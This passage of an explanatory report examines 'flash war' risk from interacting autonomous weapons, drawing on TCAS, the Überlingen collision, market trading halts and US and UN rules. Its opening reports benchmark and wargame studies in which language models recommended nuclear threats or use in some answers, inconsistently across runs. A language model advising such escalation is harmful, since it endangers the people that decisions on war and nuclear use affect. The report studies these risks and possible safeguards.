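In a larger study, models recommended using nuclear weapons much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

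The gap between the two studies arises partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. To reach 95 per cent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. The remaining difference could come from the opponent's reactions, Payne's rules or the different models, but the two studies are not enough to separate these causes.

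The answers in the larger study were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. A side that tested its rival's model once could easily misjudge it. But these were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

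All these simulations proceed in turns, with pages of written reasoning, so they provide no evidence about reactions within a fraction of a second. A language model trained on Cold War writing about strategy may also reproduce ideas about credibility and resolve that are absent from an interceptor's software. The simulations are most relevant to forces that use language models to advise commanders or direct other machines.

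### Objections to the flash-war argument

Weapons, unlike share prices, have to move through space, which takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. This is a good reason to doubt that a whole war could start in seconds. But two swarms a kilometre apart, flying towards each other at 50 metres a second each, meet in ten seconds, and radars and jammers can react much faster. Delay also slows this kind of spiral without stopping it, so it helps only if someone uses the time to intervene. In Richardson's unstable case, the two states' efforts eventually double about every three and a half years. If each state learns of the other's effort five years late, the efforts still grow without limit, but take about 23 years to double.

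Commanders also have strong reasons to keep control. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of rapid friendly fire gives armed forces an incentive to keep people involved in decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This makes an automatic nuclear launch less likely, but most of those promises would not prevent a conventional clash that left leaders with a nuclear decision to make. RAND's players also raised or lowered their machines' autonomy to send signals, so commanders who want control may still give some up to look determined. And people who are formally in control may have little control in practice, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

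A flash war is probably much rarer than a flash crash, because trading programs interact all day while opposing forces are mostly apart, so an escalation spiral has fewer chances to start. The risk is concentrated where forces meet regularly. If patrols meet twenty times a day along a tense border, and one meeting in 10,000 starts a spiral, the chance of at least one spiral in a year is 52 per cent.

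Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of automation hope machines without fear or an instinct for self-preservation could wait before returning fire. A commander can accept the loss of a cheap drone, so an engineer could program it to hold fire until a second sensor confirmed an attack. This objection is serious because the spiral in the strait depended on the firing rule as well as on speed. But a side that waits may lose its swarm to one that does not, so Altmann and Sauer expect competition to favour the faster rule.

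Fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that language models may lack this restraint. Johnson similarly argues that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be destabilising. Neither argument settles how restrained a narrow system would be, because that depends on the rules and training its makers give it.

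### Evidence from real events

Altmann and Sauer support their argument with the Amazon prices, the flash crash and the Cold War false alarms. In none of these cases did the automated systems of two opposing forces start a battle. The false alarms are the closest military evidence, but they involved one side's sensors and ended because people intervened. RAND suggests learning from past cases in which autonomous systems engaged friendly or civilian targets by mistake. Those accidents show how a machine can mistakenly attack first, but not whether an enemy's machine would respond and cause the fighting to escalate.

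The argument that a flash war could happen therefore rests on reasoning, civilian analogies and simulations. A small real incident might also be hard to recognise, because each side would have only its own logs, in which the other side might appear to have acted first, and neither side would have much reason to publish its logs.

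## Ways to make joint behaviour more predictable

A country can study and restrain its own software, but it cannot rehearse with its enemy's. Some measures uncover interaction effects before a battle, while others limit the damage from effects that nobody found in time. Most have a drawback in combat, because a force that reacts more cautiously to a friendly machine's mistake may also react more cautiously to an attack.

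### Joint testing and shared simulation

Joint tests can reveal conflicting rules and feedback loops among systems on the same side. Since testers cannot cover every combination, Porter and colleagues propose narrowing the search in stages. Testers would first run the most important combinations through many fast, simplified simulations. They would then examine any odd behaviour in slower, more detailed simulations, and use live tests only for the cases that matter most.

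Porter and colleagues recommend checking the simulations with a regular joint exercise for every autonomous system that is mature enough. Systems already in service would take part too, because a new system can make an old one behave oddly. The systems would meet as the exercise unfolded rather than in planned encounters, and testers would check afterwards whether the simulations reproduced what happened. Troops would also practise working with the systems.

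Such an exercise has too few encounters to measure rare failures. But even 50 encounters between two systems may show that a simulator makes drones turn too sharply or omits delays on the radio link, and correcting such errors improves every later simulated encounter.

Joint tests can be easier if a system uses separate software components to label objects and to decide how to respond to them. In an autonomous fighter built this way, testers can change the label passed between the two components so that the fighter treats an American F-35 as a Chinese jet. This tests the fighter's decisions, but not whether it would recognise a real Chinese jet.

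Porter and colleagues would give most of this work to one central organisation. If twenty offices each tested their own system with the other nineteen, they would run 380 sets of tests, covering each of the 190 pairs twice. A central organisation could avoid this duplication, build common simulations and bring together the few people who understand both AI and simulation. The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems might take on part of this role. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office can already influence testing priorities across the services, although that is much weaker than a duty to run joint tests.

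Pressure to field equipment quickly works against joint testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 tells officials to speed up approval of counter-drone systems by reusing other services' test results. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because a base without defences may lose people while it waits for a test. But an interaction effect can appear when an unchanged interceptor moves to a base with a different radar, and an official who checked only the interceptor for changes would see no need for a new review.

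### Recorders on every system

After an accident, investigators can tell an interaction effect from a fault in one machine only if they know what each machine detected and decided, and when. Human observers could never write down enough of this, so Porter and colleagues want every autonomous system to record its own decisions and the conditions in which it made them. They also want a secure way to collect the records from exercises and missions. After the drone-boat collision of July 2025, for example, such a record could have shown whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or relied on an old position report.

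The recorders need synchronized clocks. Suppose a radar sends a false track at noon and a launcher reacts half a second later. If the launcher's clock is one second slow, its log will show the reaction happening before the track that caused it. Many machines take the time from navigation satellites, so jamming could make timestamps unreliable in the battles investigators most want to understand.

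Recorders also create a security risk, because an enemy who recovers a crashed drone might learn from its records how it chooses targets. Sending the records home by radio would use capacity that the force needs for fighting, so most records would stay on the machine until it returned, and they might be lost if another machine destroyed it. Buyers also have to secure the legal right to the data. Porter and colleagues report that companies' claims to proprietary software had already prevented testers from seeing how several systems made decisions.

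### Fielding one capability at a time

Some weapons are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues suggest approving them gradually, much as junior doctors begin with low-risk work under close supervision. A force would first approve only the least risky useful capability. The machine would also run the rest of its software, but would record what that software would have done instead of acting on it.

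An autonomous fighter, for instance, might begin with reconnaissance only. On each flight it would also record when it would have jammed an enemy radar. If evaluators judged those decisions sound, it could start jamming with a person's approval for each attack, and later take on riskier tasks.

Recording a system's decisions without carrying them out is a good way to find mistakes the system makes on its own, but it can miss feedback loops because the decisions don't affect anything outside the system. If the coastal base tested its battle-management software this way, no interceptors would launch, so the classifier could not mislabel one as an attack drone. The software could make faultless decisions for a month and still start a runaway loop on the first day of real launches. To find the loop, testers would have to launch real interceptors or insert simulated ones into the radar data.

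Porter and colleagues support the idea by comparing it with medical training and a similar practice at the carmaker Tesla. They offer no results from a weapon. The drawback in a war is that a force would own capabilities it had not yet approved, and a commander under attack might well switch them on anyway.

### How two airliners choose opposite manoeuvres

Shared rules of behaviour directly address conflicts between systems, and Wallin wants them for autonomous weapons. Airliners have used such a rule for decades in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

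Each aircraft's TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit calculates each aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes, then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before they meet. Two aircraft 14 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have 35 seconds, which at cruising altitude is about when TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

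The first unit to act compares a climb with a descent, chooses the one that would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft, and transmits its choice. The other unit then has to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. No two aircraft share a number, so this rule always resolves the conflict. The two copies of Call ASAP had no such rule, and they kept blocking each other.

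At TCAS's usual initial rate of 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs or descends about 230 metres in 30 seconds. Two aircraft that start at the same altitude end up about 460 metres apart vertically if one climbs and the other descends, but they gain no vertical separation if both descend.

A similar rule would suit patrol boats or supply drones, which could break ties by serial number. But TCAS depends on aircraft replying accurately to every query. A military drone that did this would reveal its position, and an enemy could imitate its replies to push other drones off course. Encryption would help, but every unit would need the right codes, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of its codes.

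### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS collision-avoidance units. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning on his radar display. It had also disabled his main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

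The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

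The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but their instructions conflicted with the controller's. He could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen. German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against TCAS instructions, but also that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001.

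Aviation authorities afterwards made the priority clear, so pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Engineers also made the software better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. A military standard would need both a priority rule and the ability to reverse instructions, since a commander may order a boat to the left just as its collision software turns it to the right. But if the software always had priority, an enemy could more easily steer the boats with false replies.

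### Trading halts after the flash crash

Halts interrupt feedback loops. A five-second pause preceded the recovery of the futures market in May 2010, and American regulators soon extended the idea to shares. Under the rule in force since 2013, shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $40 can no longer sell for one cent. If the best offers stay at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

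The exchanges also tightened the limits for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market reached the 7 per cent limit on four days but never the 13 per cent limit. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

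The limits on single shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when trading halted 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not easily work out what a basket was worth while some of its shares had stopped trading. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Halting trading in one share was a sensible safeguard, but halting it in hundreds at once produced an interaction effect.

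Halts can speed up the fall they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins, and each sale brings the limit closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 January, the market reached the second limit about six minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January, it took about two minutes, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

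This looks like a magnet effect, since the two limits were so close together, but a frightened market might have kept falling anyway. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) offers better evidence that the effect exists, using detailed records of many shares in Taiwan. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one.

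### Pausing when the enemy does not

A military pause has to be selective, because an attacking drone keeps flying during the pause. The coastal base could stop launching interceptors at tracks that first appeared within 500 metres of its own launchers, while still launching at those that came in from the sea. This would break most runaway loops, because mislabelled interceptors start near the launchers, but it would also leave the base open to a drone that saboteurs released nearby.

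The software could pause if it has launched more than three interceptors for each object that the radar first detected at long range. It would then allow three launches against a single drone and 90 against an attack by 30 drones. A fixed number of launches would be a bad trigger, because the base would reach it during a real mass attack.

All the linked systems have to pause together, which the stock exchanges failed to do in 2010. Each system also needs a safe way to wait and a gradual way to restart, to avoid problems like those that followed when the drone boats idled and AWS's machines reconnected.

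Ending a pause can be dangerous too. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the order to leave standby caused the launch. Commanders may also fire early because they expect the software to lock the launchers, which would create a magnet effect. An enemy who learned what triggers a pause could use decoys to cause one and attack during it.

### Limits on rate, range and number

Fixed limits cap the damage a loop can do before someone steps in, though they do not lower the loop gain. If the coastal base's launcher may fire only four interceptors a minute without further approval, it can waste at most 20 in five minutes. The same limit would be disastrous if twelve drones arrived in one minute. A commander could be allowed to lift it, but would need time to decide whether the twelve tracks were real.

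Engineers can put such limits in a separate safety program. Porter and colleagues describe software that the US Air Force was developing for tests of autonomous aircraft. If an aircraft breaks a limit, for example by leaving its permitted area, a simpler safety program takes control. Testers can then trust the limit without understanding everything the main software might do.

A safety program adds rules that may conflict with another machine's. For example, an escort drone turns back when it reaches the edge of its permitted area, but the drone it protects may fly on alone. Engineers would need to test both drones' permitted areas together.

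Limits on number help against shared faults as well as loops. If a navy with 30 boats updates three a night, a faulty update stops three boats instead of all 30, provided someone checks those three before more are updated. But an urgent correction would take ten nights to reach every boat. Until then, the old and new software versions would have to work together, which is also a drawback of mixed fleets.

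### Looser coupling

A force can also make its systems react less strongly to one another. For example, the three command posts that overcorrected a surplus of six patrol drones in the north could each send a third of the surplus south, or two drones, instead of all six. Together they would correct the imbalance exactly. If an enemy destroys one post, the other two send a total of four and correct most of the remaining surplus in the next round. If a fourth post joins and follows the same rule, the posts send a total of eight, but they soon correct the error of two. The system stays stable with up to five posts, so nobody has to know exactly how many are working.

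To reduce how strongly the systems affect one another, each should make smaller changes in response to the others' reports, or wait for evidence from a second sensor before doing anything irreversible. The reports should still arrive promptly, because late corrections can make a disturbance grow.

Local backups help limit cascading failures. A radio relay with a battery can keep working for a while after its generator fails, and a boat that can navigate from a chart can keep going without a satellite signal. These backups add weight and cost, and a machine that keeps operating after it loses contact may act on outdated information. Cutting links altogether is even riskier, since isolation probably contributed to the Tornado shootdown.

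### What one supervisor can handle

Human supervisors could in principle catch almost any interaction effect, including those no designer foresaw, but their attention is limited. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

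If each drone needs ten seconds of attention every two minutes, one person could in theory supervise twelve, but would have no time to spare. Limiting the supervisor's workload to 70 per cent of the available time reduces the number to eight.

This calculation assumes that the drones need help at different times, but interaction effects often make them need it together. If all eight need help at once, the last waits 70 seconds for its turn. At 50 metres a second, it flies 3.5 kilometres in that time. An experiment that spreads problems evenly over an hour may therefore overestimate what a supervisor can manage in a battle.

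More automation can raise the number of systems one person can supervise. In exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, single operators supervised swarms of more than 100 robots by giving orders to groups. Julie Adams and colleagues studied the operators' workload and found that they were overloaded only for short periods. However, those operators were directing missions in an exercise, not approving each action in real combat.

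People cannot intervene in the fastest loops as they run, so supervisors have to set limits beforehand. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, allows a pilot about five seconds to begin responding to its first instruction. A loop that runs ten times a second completes 50 cycles in that time.

Porter and colleagues ask testers to establish what role a person has in each task. The person may choose every action, watch and intervene, or start the task and then pay no attention. A machine can also supervise a person, as when an automatic system takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Testers should also measure operators' workload and whether they trust the machine to the right degree, as the Patriot crews did not.

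### What official rules require

The Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates its latest update to January 2023. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, and new tests of safety features after the system changes. A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator. But the directive provides for approving weapons individually and sets out no separate test for two approved weapons that meet on a battlefield.

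On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported that the update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

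CSIS argues that the rules should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security says tighter definitions would be enough. The CSIS approach would do more to address interaction effects, because one review would have to cover the sensor, the classifier and the launcher together. Reviewers would still have to decide which chain to examine in a network that can connect any sensor to any launcher.

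International talks among the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons face the same difficulty. A draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for states to limit target types, area, duration and number of engagements, ensure people could deactivate weapons in time, and test them in realistic simulations. It also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. That prohibition could cover an interaction effect, but the draft did not mention interactions between separate systems.

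In September 2026, states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed on a non-binding text, after the United States sought flexibility on human judgement (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also no longer mentions design and development, when engineers could most easily prevent two systems from clashing.

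The same text may nevertheless apply to networks. It describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could include a loose network in which the machines that find, confirm and strike a target differ each time. States might then have to review a sensor's legality merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon, and they could not always know in advance which combination to review. The chair of the talks said the old and new wording meant essentially the same thing.

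That November, the states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted immediate negotiations on a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. If such a ban covered only weapons that are unpredictable on their own, it would miss those that become unpredictable only when they interact with other machines.
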